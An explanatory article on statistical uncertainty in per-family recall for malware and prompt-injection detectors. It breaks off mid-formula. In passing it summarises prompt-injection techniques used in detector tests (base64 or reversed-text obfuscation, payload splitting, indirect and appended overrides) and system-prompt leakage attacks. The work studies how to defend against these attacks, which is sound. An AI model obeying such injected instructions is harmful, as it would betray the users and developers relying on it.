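# Statistical uncertainty in per-class recall when a classifier is tested on few benchmark splits

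## Recall, families and splits, and what a measured recall estimates

Recall is the share of actual positive cases that a classifier flags. The positives are malicious files for a malware detector and attack prompts for a filter in front of a chatbot. Researchers estimate recall by running the classifier on labelled samples it was not trained on, and the estimate carries some chance error because the number of test samples is finite. Security data add another, often larger, source of error because malicious samples come in families, which are groups of related samples such as one malware lineage or the prompts that one attack method produces. A detector can catch nearly every member of one family and almost none of another, so its measured recall depends heavily on which families are in the test.

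Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?*, had this problem with 184 families of Windows malware. They trained MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, on the five families that had each given the best average recall on the others when used alone for training. Average recall was about 70%, but results varied so much between families that they found it hard to tell whether a difference in performance "comes from luck or true effect". If a rival model reached 73% on the same test, it may be better at detecting malware, or it may have done well on two or three families that a different test would have left out.

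The improvements debated in this field are small, which makes the problem worse. Vendors run detectors on hundreds of millions of machines, and Patel and colleagues point out that a change of 0.1% at that scale can mean an overwhelming number of false alarms. Academic datasets that include the raw programs hold only tens of thousands of files.

### Recall, false positives and the threshold

A detector's results on a test set reduce to four counts. True positives (TP) are malicious samples that it flags, and false negatives (FN) are malicious samples that it misses. False positives (FP) are benign samples that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are benign samples that it lets through. Then:

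recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) gives all four counts for a detector of prompt injection, an attack in which someone inserts their own instructions into the text that a language model reads. On average over three training runs, the detector caught 533 of 811 attacks, a recall of 65.7%. It flagged 24 of 418 benign prompts, a false positive rate of 5.7%.

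Benign samples do not count toward recall, but people forget this when they judge how large a test was. In an example from *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026), experts label 2,000 texts and find 300 positives, so the sample size for recall is 300.

Most detectors produce a score and flag every input that scores at or above a decision threshold. Akhi's detector picks whichever class has the larger score, which amounts to a threshold of 0.50 on the probability of an attack. Lowering a threshold can raise recall and the false positive rate but never reduce either. A rule that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless, because it also flags every benign input. One public detector, released by the company deepset, came close to that rule on Akhi's test, where it caught every attack but also flagged 332 of the 418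 benign prompts. A recall figure therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold, and one model's lead in recall can come entirely from a looser threshold.

A detector has two classes, malicious and benign, and families are subgroups of the malicious class. Per-family recall is the same formula applied to one family's samples. Other systems try to name the family, so each family is its own class and per-class recall is the same as per-family recall. The family classifier in *EMBER2024* (2025), for example, chooses among 2,358 malware families. A detector succeeds on a sample of the LockBit ransomware if it flags the file as malicious, while a family classifier must label it LockBit.

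Family labels are less reliable than they look, since they usually come from software too. Patel and colleagues took theirs from AVClass, a tool that derives a family name from antivirus products' labels. If two analysts group the samples differently, they get different per-family recall for the same detector.

### Random, stratified and family-disjoint splits

A split divides the data into a training part and a test part. A random split assigns each sample to a part purely by chance. A stratified split also assigns samples at random, but does so within groups, so that a fixed share of each group goes into each part. For example, *EMBER2024* puts 90% of each family into training and 10% into validation. With either kind of split, nearly every test sample has close relatives in the training data.

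In a family-disjoint split, no family appears in both the training and test parts. Patel and colleagues built thirty of these splits, ten at each of three levels of difficulty, each with ten families for training and ten others for testing. A family such as "cycbot" may be in the training part of one split and the test part of another. Leaving out one family at a time and retraining each time is a special case of family-disjoint splitting.

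Patel and colleagues prefer disjoint splits because overlap leaks information. A detector that has learned features specific to one family will recognise other members of that family, so its test score will overstate its general ability to detect malware.

The gap can be large. When Akhi trained the prompt-injection detector on a random 90:10 split, it scored 100% accuracy in all three runs. The dataset's prompts come from templates, and 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. When Akhi withheld three attack types from training, accuracy fell to 75.5%. The 811 attacks in that test still included 323 of types the detector had trained on, and in a repeated set of runs it caught all 323. On the 488 attacks of withheld types, recall was about 45%, calculated from Akhi's per-type results.

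Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found the same pattern with datasets instead of families. Fomin pooled 18 collections of benign and malicious prompts and scored classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. The AUC was 0.996 under stratified cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, and 0.912 when one whole dataset was held out at a time.

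Whether a random split is appropriate depends on what the recall is supposed to estimate. If a detector will be used on new samples from families it was trained on, a stratified split reproduces those conditions quite well.

### Four terms for chance error

The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation it would have over repeated draws of the test data, which is roughly the typical size of the chance error. In Anglin's example, the model finds 264 of the 300 positives, a recall of 88%, with a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points.

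A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, computed by a procedure meant to capture the true value at a stated rate. Its coverage is the rate the procedure actually achieves, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that coverage describes a long run of intervals, not any single one.

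A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation were true, including the hypothesis under test (usually "no difference"). Because the calculation assumes that chance alone produced the difference between two detectors, p = 0.08 does not mean there is an 8% chance that it did. Greenland and colleagues add that a small p-value may instead come from the failure of some other assumption. With malware, independence is the first assumption to suspect, because a thousand samples from one family amount to far fewer than a thousand separate pieces of evidence about families in general.

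### Three targets of inference

Those definitions depend on "the true value", which can refer to three different quantities. Papers often do not specify which one.

Let r(f, g) be the true recall of a trained model f on family g, meaning the share of all the family's samples, collected or not, that f would flag. Let w(g) be the weight of family g in the average, where the weights add up to one.

The first target is the recall of this trained model on these families:

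R1 = Σ w(g) · r(f, g)

The second is the recall of this training procedure on these families. Here F stands for whatever model the procedure would produce from a fresh training set of the same size and a fresh random seed, and E for the average over such models:

R2 = Σ w(g) · E[r(F, g)]

The third is the recall of this procedure on families not yet seen. G is now a random draw from the families that the detector will meet later and that were absent from its training:

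R3 = E[r(F, G)]

A measured recall M misses the third target by the sum of three errors:

M − R3 = (M − R1) + (R1 − R2) + (R2 − R3)

The first bracket is sampling error, the chance variation in which samples were in the test. The second is chance variation in training, and the third is chance variation in which families the test contained. Only the first bracket matters for estimating R1, but a claim about R3 has to account for all three.

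| What could have come out differently | This model, these families | This procedure, these families | This procedure, new families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which samples of each family are in the test | noise | noise | noise |
| Training data and random seed | fixed | noise | noise |
| Which families are in the test | fixed | fixed | noise |

The distinction between R1 and R2 is established. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer et al., 2024) separates the risk of a model from the expected risk of a method. Risk is the average error that one specific model, trained on one specific dataset, makes on new data from the same distribution. Expected risk averages this over all possible training sets of a given size. If we consider only positives and count each miss as an error of 1, recall is one minus the risk. A company about to ship a finished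 detector needs the risk, while a researcher who claims that one training method beats another needs the expected risk.

The difference between risk and expected risk depends on the learning method. For stable methods such as linear regression, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues note, most of the uncertainty usually comes from the finite test set. For flexible methods, such as random forests with many input features, risk and expected risk can differ substantially. They also note that the usual intervals leave out variation from the choice of split and from randomness in training. When Akhi retrained the same model on the same data with three random seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. For the smallest version of the model, it was 10.2 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but a lead of two or three points in a single run of such a model is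 weak evidence that its method is better.

Neither risk nor expected risk covers the third target, R3, because both assume that training and test samples come independently from one distribution, and a family that did not exist at training time breaks that assumption. Anglin, writing about text from psychology, asks whether the corpus is a sample of the texts that the classifier will be used on or the whole population of them. The same question can be used to decide whether R3 matters. For example, if a classifier of therapists' utterances will never be used on a therapist outside the corpus, it can learn each therapist's habits of speech without harm, and the split does not need to keep therapists apart. If it will be used on new therapists, the split has to put each therapist entirely on one side, and the interval has to reflect that the therapists are themselves a sample.

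The same reasoning applies to malware families as to therapists. A team that sorts a closed archive of known ransomware has the whole population of families. Almost everyone else expects new families, and Patel and colleagues treat detecting them as the ultimate goal of any malware detector, so they prefer family-disjoint splits.

*New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction for language models. It separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include the uncertainty from which questions were selected for the test. In NIST's comparison, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy,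 and both results are correct. Similarly, one malware detector can clearly outperform another on the tested families even when there is no clear winner across families in general.

The fourth combination is one finished model on unseen families, which is probably what the buyer of a detector cares about most. Since the buyer gets only this model, the noise comes from which families happened to be tested rather than from chance variation in training.

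### Averaging over families or over samples

There are two natural choices for the weights w(g), and they can give very different answers. Equal weights give the average over families, which machine-learning researchers call the macro average. Weights proportional to the number of samples in each family give the average over samples, which is the same as the recall on the pooled samples.

Iqbal, Asif and colleagues (2026) report both in *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution*. Their system starts with a lightweight static analysis of each file. If the result is inconclusive, it moves on to evidence that takes more resources to collect, such as the file's behaviour in a sandbox. On a stratified split, with every family present in training, it caught 88.3% of the ransomware. They then tested it on 16 families, treating each in turn as unseen. Recall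 ranged from 27.61% for WannaCry to 63.76% for Qilin, and averaged 43.73% over families and 55.07% over samples.

GandCrab, LockBit and Zeppelin account for most of the gap between the average over samples and the average over families. They supply 17,009 of the 22,258 samples, about 76%, and their recalls are all between 58% and 63%, so they largely determine the average over samples. The average over families is lower because it gives them only three sixteenths of the weight, and the other thirteen families have an average recall of just under 40%.

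The average recall over samples minus the average over families equals the covariance between family size and recall, divided by the mean family size. The two averages therefore agree if family size and recall are uncorrelated, or if all families are the same size, as in the data of Patel and colleagues, where each family contributes 2,000 test samples.

Medical statisticians met this problem in trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. In *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022) imagine three clusters of 10 participants, where a treatment has an effect of 5, and three clusters of 100, where it has an effect of 1. The average effect is 1.4 across participants and 3 across clusters. Both averages are correct, and Kahan and colleagues advise investigators to decide at the outset which one they want to estimate.

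If future ransomware had the same mix of families as this collection, and all of them were new to the detector, the detector would flag about 55% of the files. If a new family appeared and all we knew was that it resembled these sixteen, the best guess for its recall would be about 44%. The second figure seems more useful for planning against new families, because the 55% depends on a mix that may only reflect which samples people managed to gather. GandCrab, LockBit and Zeppelin make up three-quarters of the ransomware in this collection, but they may not make up the same share of next year's attacks.

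Iqbal and colleagues describe their dataset as 8,013 ransomware samples, which does not fit with 22,258 held-out ones, and they do not explain the difference. Beside each recall they also report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged files that are malicious). Every F1 score matches what a precision of essentially 100% would give. Either the detector raised almost no false alarms in these runs or the runs contained no benign files, and in the second case there is no false positive rate to set beside the recalls. The averages follow correctly from the per-family figures, so the study still shows how the two averages can differ.

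A high average over samples can hide families that a detector misses altogether. *VOLTRON* (2025) reports a detection rate of 95.20% and a false positive rate of 2.72% for a detector built to catch new malware families, but the detector caught nothing in 7 of the 54 test families. Those seven zeros limit the average over families to at most 47/54, or 87%. So if both results come from the same test, the 95.20% must be an average over samples, and the seven missed families must be small. The family classifier in *EMBER2024* also scored markedly lower under macro averaging, which the paper attributes mainly to a lack of training data for the many small families.

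The choice of target also changes how precise a figure is, even when the figure stays the same. If the sixteen families are the whole population and their samples count as independent, the 43.73% has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which comes from the finite number of test samples. If the sixteen are a random sample of ransomware families, the spread between families also contributes to the error. Their recalls have a standard deviation of about 13 points, which divided by the square root of 16 gives a standard error of about 3.3 points, about four times as large. Testing more samples from the same families would reduce the first standard error but barely reduce the second.

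Even 3.3 points understates the uncertainty, because the sixteen families were not drawn at random. They come from a collection of 533 and include some of the most notorious ransomware families. Patel and colleagues likewise used the 184 most frequent families in their corpus. A standard error accounts for variation from random sampling but cannot correct for a preference for large, well-documented families, which is a weakness when the claim concerns families that nobody has seen yet.

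## Why recall differs between families and between splits

A detector's measured recall would change if someone repeated the experiment with different test files or families, a different training set, or just a different random seed. The remedy depends on which of these causes most of the change.

### Measured recall as a sum of terms

Statisticians often write a measurement as an average plus one term for each source of variation. Let y(g, s) be the recall measured on family g in split s, where s covers everything about training that could have come out differently, including the training data and the random seed. Then:

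y(g, s) = μ + a(g) + b(s) + c(g, s) + e(g, s)

μ is the average true recall over all the families and splits that could have come up. The family term a(g) is positive for a family that tends to be easy whatever the split. The split term b(s) raises or lowers recall on every family, and might be negative if training went badly. The interaction c(g, s) is the extra effect of the training run for split s on family g, for example when the training data happen to include a close relative of that family. The last term, e(g, s), is sampling error.

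These terms make up the three errors that make measured recall differ from recall on new families. With equal weights, the error from the choice of families is the average of a(g), the error from training is b(s) plus the average of c(g, s), and the sampling error is the average of e(g, s).

If the terms are independent, their variances add. The family, split and interaction terms have variances σ_F², σ_S² and σ_I². If the trained model's true recall on a family is r and the test has n independent samples of that family, the sampling error has variance r(1 − r)/n, the same as the proportion of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability r. The symbol v denotes the average of r(1 − r) over families.

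Now take one split, test on G families and average the results. Every family in the split has the same b(s), so averaging does nothing to it. The other terms differ from family to family, so their variances shrink by a factor of G:

Var(average) = σ_S² + (σ_F² + σ_I² + v/n) / G

With S independent splits, all tested on the same G families but with fresh samples each time, the variance becomes:

Var(average) = σ_F²/G + σ_S²/S + σ_I²/(GS) + v/(GSn)

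The family term still shrinks only with G, because a hard family is hard in every split. If each split had its own G families, σ_F² would also be divided by GS. In practice, repeated splits of one dataset share samples, so their errors are correlated and the second formula underestimates the variance.

Suppose μ is 70%, the family and interaction terms together have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and the split term has a standard deviation of 3 points. The test has ten families with 2,000 samples each. The average of r(1 − r) equals μ(1 − μ) minus the variance of r, so it is about 0.21 − 0.09 = 0.12. In squared percentage points, the families contribute 900/10 = 90, the split contributes 9, and sampling contributes 0.06. These add up to about 99, so the standard error is about 10 points. Testing ten times as many samples per family would leave it at about 10 points, but testing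 forty families instead of ten would reduce it to 5.6.

### Finite test samples

Those numbers are made up, but Patel and colleagues did test on 2,000 samples per family. At a recall of 70%, the standard error for one family is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 2,000), or about 1 point, so the measured recall will usually be within 2 points of the true one. If all 184 families had a true recall of 70%, nearly all the measured recalls would lie between 67% and 73%.

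When MalConv is trained on the five best-generalising families, recall varies between families much more than sampling error can explain, so the differences are real. The luck that worried Patel and colleagues comes from which families a test includes.

Recall is harder to interpret when a test has few samples per family. In *Phantomware*, Rullo (2026) tested MalConv on the ten most recent samples from each of 57 families of Windows malware. To simulate the early days of a malware campaign, Rullo trained the network separately for each family, using five samples of that family and all the available samples of the other 56, about 44,500 malicious files on average.

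MalConv caught all ten samples in 34 of the 57 families, or 60%. In the other 23, it missed between one and nine. Chance alone can produce a similar share of perfect scores even if no family is harder to detect than another. If every family had a true recall of 95%, the probability of catching all ten samples would be 0.95^10, or about 60%.

However, a uniform recall of 95% does not fit the rest of the results. It would produce about 28 misses in total, but MalConv missed 60 of the 570 samples. MalConv also caught only one of the ten samples from the Vflooder family. If its true recall were 95%, the chance of nine or more misses in ten would be about two in a hundred billion. A uniform recall of 89.5%, the observed average, would match the total number of misses, but only about 19 of the 57 families would then have a perfect score, fewer than observed.

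Recall differs between families, and the published totals give a minimum estimate of how much. One family had nine misses and another, Mira, had one. The spread is smallest if the other 21 families with misses shared the remaining 50 as evenly as possible. Even then, the measured recalls would have a standard deviation of 16 points. Subtracting the variance expected from ten samples per family leaves a standard deviation of about 13 points.

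This calculation treats the ten samples as independent, but a family's ten newest files could be near copies of one another. Nine misses would then be closer to one independent observation than to nine. Rullo also trained a separate model for each family, so Vflooder's result combines the difficulty of the family with the effects of that one training run. The experiment shows that recall varies beyond sampling error, but it cannot separate a(g) from the training terms.

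### Family difficulty

Separating those terms requires results for many families under many different training sets. Patel and colleagues trained MalConv 184 times, each time on 8,000 samples of a single family and 8,000 benign files, and tested every model on all 184 families. This produced a matrix of 33,856 recalls, with a row for each training family and a column for each test family. The diagonal holds the recalls for models tested on the family they were trained on.

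A heatmap of the matrix shows dark bands. A dark column is a family with a low a(g), which models rarely detect whichever family they trained on. Dark rows are families with a low b(s), and training on them does little to help a model detect the others. The variation that rows and columns don't explain is interaction, plus a little sampling error.

Patel and colleagues then repeated the exercise with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, using hand-designed features of each file instead of the raw bytes. They got a nearly identical matrix. This suggests that much of a family's difficulty comes from the family and the training data, and relatively little from the choice of model. It also means that two detectors tested on the same families tend to do well or badly on the same ones, so the difference between their averages has less error than the error in each average would suggest.

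Commercial products show a similar pattern. *AndroTruth* (2025), a dataset of Android malware, records how many antivirus engines flagged each sample. At least 42 engines flagged each Cookiethief sample, while RelayNFC samples averaged about 13 detections and some Gigabud samples had none. The engines are not fully independent, since some vendors license each other's engines or share data. Even so, the agreement across so many products suggests that difficulty depends partly on the family, not just on the detector.

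*VOLTRON* failed to detect any samples from seven of 54 Android families, each of which had only a few samples. Chance is very unlikely to explain this many complete failures if every family had the same true recall. At 95.2%, the detector's overall rate, a family with just two samples would go entirely undetected about once in 430 cases. The small samples do leave each family's recall very uncertain. For example, a family with a true recall of 50% and three test samples has a one-in-eight chance of scoring zero.

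Between-family variance can be small. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, a detector of prompts that try to make a chatbot reveal its developer's hidden instructions. The researchers withheld one attack family at a time, trained on the rest, and tested on about 1,000 attacks from the withheld family. Recall was 100% on three families and 99.9% on the fourth, with no false positives. σ_F² is therefore close to zero for these families, and a few hundred samples from any one of them would give about the same recall. But four families that pursue the same goal are a narrow sample and provide little evidence about recall on a fifth that works differently.

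### The draw of training data

Patel and colleagues also trained on the best k families for values of k from 5 to 35. The average recall over all 184 families varied between 71% and 81% with no steady trend. The test families were the same throughout, and an average over 368,000 test samples has a sampling error of less than 0.1 percentage points. The differences of up to ten points therefore come from training, whether from the choice of families or from randomness in the runs. Adding training families also did not remove the spread in recall between test families.

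A deliberately bad choice of training families had a much larger effect. Trained on the ten families that generalised worst, MalConv detected essentially 100% of those ten and almost nothing else. These families are so distinctive that the network could learn to recognise each one and treat everything else as benign. The result shows how far recall can fall when the training data do not resemble the test data, although a random split would be very unlikely to produce this training set.

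Akhi's prompt-injection detector had an accuracy of 100% on random splits and 75.5% with three attack types withheld. The standard deviation between its training runs was 3.3 points, but this does not include the effect of withholding different types, which the results by type suggest could be far larger. In a repeated set of runs, the detector caught 88.1% of payload-splitting attacks, which break an instruction into pieces that the model reassembles. It caught only 18.2% of obfuscated attacks, which hide the instruction in an encoding such as base64 or reversed text.

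It is tempting to conclude that obfuscated attacks are simply hard. Akhi ran another detector, ProtectAI v2, on the same attacks, and it found them easy:

| Attack type | Test attacks | Akhi's detector | ProtectAI v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | 300 | 18.2% | 100.0% |
| Payload splitting | 180 | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Indirect injection (inside a quoted document) | 190 | 100.0% | 78.9% |
| Appended override (after the document) | 133 | 100.0% | 80.5% |

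Both detectors started from the same pretrained language model, so they differ mainly in their training data. Akhi's detector had trained on indirect injection and appended override but not on the other two types. The four recalls for obfuscation and indirect injection average 74.3%. Two terms of about 15 points each describe the average gap between the detectors and the average gap between the attack types. The interaction term is larger, at about 26 points. The 18.2% recall is 74.3 − 15.2 − 15.2 − 25.7.

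MalConv and XGBoost were trained on the same families, so their near-identical matrices need not conflict with this. A family's difficulty depends partly on the detector's training data, and changing that data can turn the hard families into the easy ones.

A few training examples can greatly improve a classifier's accuracy on an attack type. Akhi added 24 examples, 15 obfuscated and 9 with split payloads, to a training set of 4,212 prompts. Accuracy on the remaining attacks of those types and the benign prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Adding 48 or 120 examples gave no further improvement. The amount of original data mattered much less, since training on a quarter of it gave 76.2% on the full test, about the same as training on all of it. A random split can therefore matter a great deal for a rare family if it determines whether the training set contains a few examples of that family or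 none.

*VOLTRON* shows how much a family-disjoint split can move the average. Its researchers divided 218 Android families into five parts with roughly equal numbers of samples, and tested on each part after training on the other four. They compared their detector with an older one, MaMaDroid:

| Fold | Test families | VOLTRON recall | MaMaDroid recall | VOLTRON false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
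| 1 | 1 | 65.9% | 47.8% | 2.90% |
| 2 | 50 | 92.1% | 91.2% | 3.83% |
| 3 | 54 | 94.4% | 89.4% | 4.91% |
| 4 | 56 | 83.0% | 74.5% | 3.12% |
| 5 | 57 | 89.8% | 65.9% | 3.34% |

The headline recall of 95.2% came from a separate split and is higher than the recall in any of the five folds, which average about 85%. A reader who saw only the headline split would overestimate the detector's recall by about ten points, even though that split contained 54 unseen families and more than 5,000 malicious samples.

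The worst fold contains a single family, Airpush/StopSMS, which had enough samples to fill a fold by itself. It is mostly adware, software that pushes unwanted advertisements, and its behavior is less clearly malicious than that of most malware. The fold has thousands of test samples, so its sampling error is under a percentage point. But G in the formula is 1 for this fold, so there are no other families to average out the difficulty of this one. Balancing the folds by number of samples gave them similar sampling errors but very different numbers of families.

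A drop on new families can also look larger than it is. *EMBER2024* tested its detector on 2,709 files from 75 families absent from training, together with 303,000 benign files. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the detector's precision across levels of recall, was 0.899, compared with 0.997 on the full test set. The paper concludes that performance clearly degrades on novel families.

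That may be right, but the two scores are not comparable. Half the files in the full test set are malicious, compared with fewer than 1% in the new-family test. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector had a recall of 94.48% on the full test, which implies a precision of about 99%. With the same recall and false positive rate on the new-family test, it would catch 2,559 malicious files and wrongly flag 3,030 benign ones, for a precision of only 46%. The score would have fallen even if new families were no harder to detect. It would be fairer to compare recall on both sets of malware at the same false positive rate.

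### Random seeds

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the order of the training data, so two runs on identical data give different models. For a few years, the main evidence on how much they differ came from image classifiers and was fairly reassuring. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) describes training a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points between runs, and some pairs of runs differed by more than a point.

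Jordan then split the test set in half to see whether the high-scoring runs were better models. The runs in the top quarter on one half beat the average run by only 0.02 points on the other half. The runs were about equally good but made their errors on different images, so some scored higher on a finite test set by chance.

To measure the real differences, Jordan recorded how often the runs misclassified each test image. If errors on different images are independent, those rates determine how much accuracy should vary between runs. Any variance beyond that reflects true differences in quality. With n test images:

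estimated true variance = n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − (1/n²) × Σ p(i)(1 − p(i))]

where p(i) is the share of runs that get image i wrong. Independent errors predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points, very close to the observed 0.149, which left a true standard deviation of about 0.03 points. The same calculation works for recall if the test items are the positives of one family.

This result applies when test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Jordan found larger true differences when the distributions differed. For networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the true standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. A family-disjoint split also shifts the distribution, so the earlier result is only weak evidence that true differences are small there.

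Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found much larger effects when they trained a speech-recognition model on recorded audiobooks with six seeds. The share of words the models got wrong varied across seeds by only 0.04 points on held-out audiobooks from the same source, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection with different speakers. The seed that did best on the held-out audiobooks did worst on Common Voice, so ordinary validation on audiobooks would not have caught the problem.

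They also looked at demographic groups, which play the role of families here. For the group with the highest error rate, results from the six seeds spanned 4.68 points, while a 95% interval computed from a single run's test recordings was only 1.76 points wide. For a set of recordings grouped by accent, they enlarged the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. This made the interval for the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22. The extra test data therefore reduced e(g, s) but had little effect on the training terms.

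Ginjala and colleagues used a decomposition much like the one above to compare the effect of the seed with that of a design choice, how heavily the system compresses audio. They ran three seeds at each of three compression levels and measured the gap in error rates between ethnic groups. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in that gap and compression for 8.3%. The remaining 6.4% combines interaction with any other noise, which can't be separated because each combination was run only once. For gender and age gaps, compression mattered far more than the seed. When the team roughly doubled the training data and made it more varied, the seed no longer dominated on most measures. Seed variance measured on one system is therefore a poor estimate of seed variance on another.

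Averaging over test sets can help, depending on which training term is large. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. When the test task differed from the training task, one classifier's score had a standard deviation between seeds of 0.10 on a single dataset and 0.05 when averaged over three. If the seed effects were independent between datasets, the expected standard deviation of the average would be 0.10/√3, or about 0.06. The variation therefore looks like the interaction c(g, s), which averages out over families, rather than b(s), which would shift all three scores together.

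Some properties vary widely with the seed even without new families. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that small changes will not alter the model's answer. Over ten seeds, this share had a standard deviation of 28.8%, compared with 0.1% for ImageNet accuracy in an earlier study by Picard. Seeds that did well on one set of test data also tended to do well on another, with correlations of 96.3% in one case and 45.5% in a second, so a large part of the difference between seeds was real.

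### Groups vary more than the whole

Recall on one group is usually less stable than accuracy on the whole test. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Matters*, divided a dataset of German credit applicants into ten folds in 100 different ways. For each division, they measured overall accuracy and the gap in recall between two age groups. The gap varied more than the accuracy. They attribute this to classifiers often failing to learn minority groups properly, which makes results for those groups unstable.

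Simple arithmetic accounts for part of this. Suppose a test has 1,000 positives, 100 of them from a minority group, and recall is 80% in both groups. The standard error is 1.3 points for overall recall and 4 points for minority recall. The gap between the groups has a standard error of 4.2 points because it combines the errors of both estimates. The gap is thus more than three times as noisy as overall recall, even without any difference in learning.

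Any group can have too few examples for a reliable comparison, even if it is not a minority or a meaningful category. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared prompts for a language model on a task of spotting contradictions, and judged each prompt by its accuracy on its worst group. When they divided the same test examples into ten random groups, the size of the effect stayed the same, but the number of statistically significant gains fell from 17 to zero because each group was too small. Malware analysts face the same problem when they divide a family into finer variants without collecting more samples.

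### The decision threshold

A change of threshold affects recall far more for some families than for others. A small shift doesn't change recall for a family whose scores lie well above the threshold. But if many of a family's samples score just below the threshold, lowering it slightly can turn most of the misses into detections. Lowering the threshold by a small amount δ raises recall on family g by about δ times the density of that family's scores at the threshold.

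Rullo's results show a change of this kind. Rullo retrained MalConv's final layer with artificial malware examples placed close to benign files, which moved the boundary between the two classes. Detections rose from 510 to 558 of the 570 samples, and from 1 to all 10 of the Vflooder samples. But the false positive rate, previously below 1%, rose to between 1% and 8% depending on which family Rullo targeted. Some of the gain in recall therefore came from flagging more files in general.

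A fixed threshold does not guarantee a fixed false positive rate. In the five folds of *VOLTRON*, ranking the folds by recall gives the same order as ranking them by false positive rate, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. The false positive rates differ by only two points, so they probably explain only a small part of the 28-point range in recall, but comparing recall at equal false positive rates would remove the doubt.

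Setting a separate threshold in each split to reach a target false positive rate helps only if there are enough benign samples. In *EMBER2024*, a 1% rate is 3,030 benign files, which is enough to set the threshold quite precisely. Among Akhi's 418 benign prompts, it is about four, so one or two unusual prompts could shift the threshold and change recall on every attack type.

Akhi's 24 added examples had a similar side effect on encoded and split text. In a separate test with encodings and ways of splitting that were absent from the dataset, the examples raised recall on malicious encoded prompts from 23.3% to 96.0%. But the share of harmless encoded prompts that the detector let through fell from 92.0% to 9.3%, and the share of harmless split prompts fell from 76.7% to 35.3%. The detector had learned to associate both forms with attacks, since its training data contained no harmless prompts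 written that way. The overall false positive rate would barely rise if the benign test data contained few such prompts.

### Wrong and missing family labels

Errors in family labels distort recall in ways that more samples cannot fix. Suppose a share q of the samples labelled as family A really belong to family B. The recall measured for A then estimates a mixture:

(1 − q) × r(A) + q × r(B)

If true recall is 90% for family A and 20% for family B, and a tenth of the samples labelled A are actually from B, the measured recall for A will be about 83%, however many samples the test has. Such mislabelling tends to make families look more alike than they are, so it hides some of the between-family variance.

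Inconsistent family names can also inflate recall. *VOLTRON* reports that antivirus vendors often use different names for the same family and that the names change over time. If a split puts samples under one name in training and samples under another in the test set, it is not family-disjoint, even though its labels suggest it is. The detector was trained on the supposedly new family, so its recall for that family will probably be too high.

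It is sometimes unclear whether a family is malware. One of the families that *VOLTRON* missed completely is PDAspy, a commercial app that records calls, messages and locations. Parents can use it to monitor their children, and others can misuse it. The researchers consider three more of the seven undetected families similarly ambiguous. Labelling these four families benign would remove four of the seven zero recalls without any change to the detector.

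In *EMBER2024*, about 16% of the malicious files in the training and test sets have no family label, often because antivirus products did not provide enough information about them. Files that few products recognise are more likely to lack a label, and they are probably harder to detect too. If so, leaving them out of per-family results would make recall look better than it is across all the malware in the dataset.

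## Confidence intervals for the recall of one family

A detector that catches 9 of 10 samples from a malware family has a measured recall of 90%, but this result is compatible with a true recall from about 60% to 98%. A short calculation gives this range for a finished model and a single family.

A finished detector either flags a given file or doesn't, so the chance lies entirely in which of the family's samples ended up in the test. Suppose the detector would flag a share p of all the family's samples. If the n test samples are independent random draws from the family, each one has probability p of being a sample that the detector flags. Some samples can be much harder than others without affecting this. The number of detections x then has a binomial distribution:

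P(x detections) = C(n, x) × p^x × (1 − p)^(n − x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x samples out of n.

Here, n is the number of test samples from this family only. In Anglin's example, setting n to 2,000, the total number of texts, instead of 300, the number of positives, would shrink the margin of error from about 3.7 percentage points to 1.4.

Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, notes that the binomial is unusual among statistical models because we can often be sure that it describes the data accurately. We can be less sure with malware, because near copies within a family are not independent draws and will probably make every interval below too narrow. The formulas also require a decision threshold that was not tuned on the same samples.

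### The formulas

Let p̂ = x/n be the measured recall. For a 95% interval, z = 1.96 and z² is about 3.84.

The Wald interval is the one in most introductory textbooks:

p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

The Wald interval relies on p̂ being approximately normally distributed around p and on the standard error calculated from p̂ being close to the true one.

The Wilson interval keeps the first approximation and drops the second. For each candidate value of p, it uses the standard error that p̂ would have if that candidate were correct. The interval contains every p that satisfies

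|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √(p(1 − p)/n)

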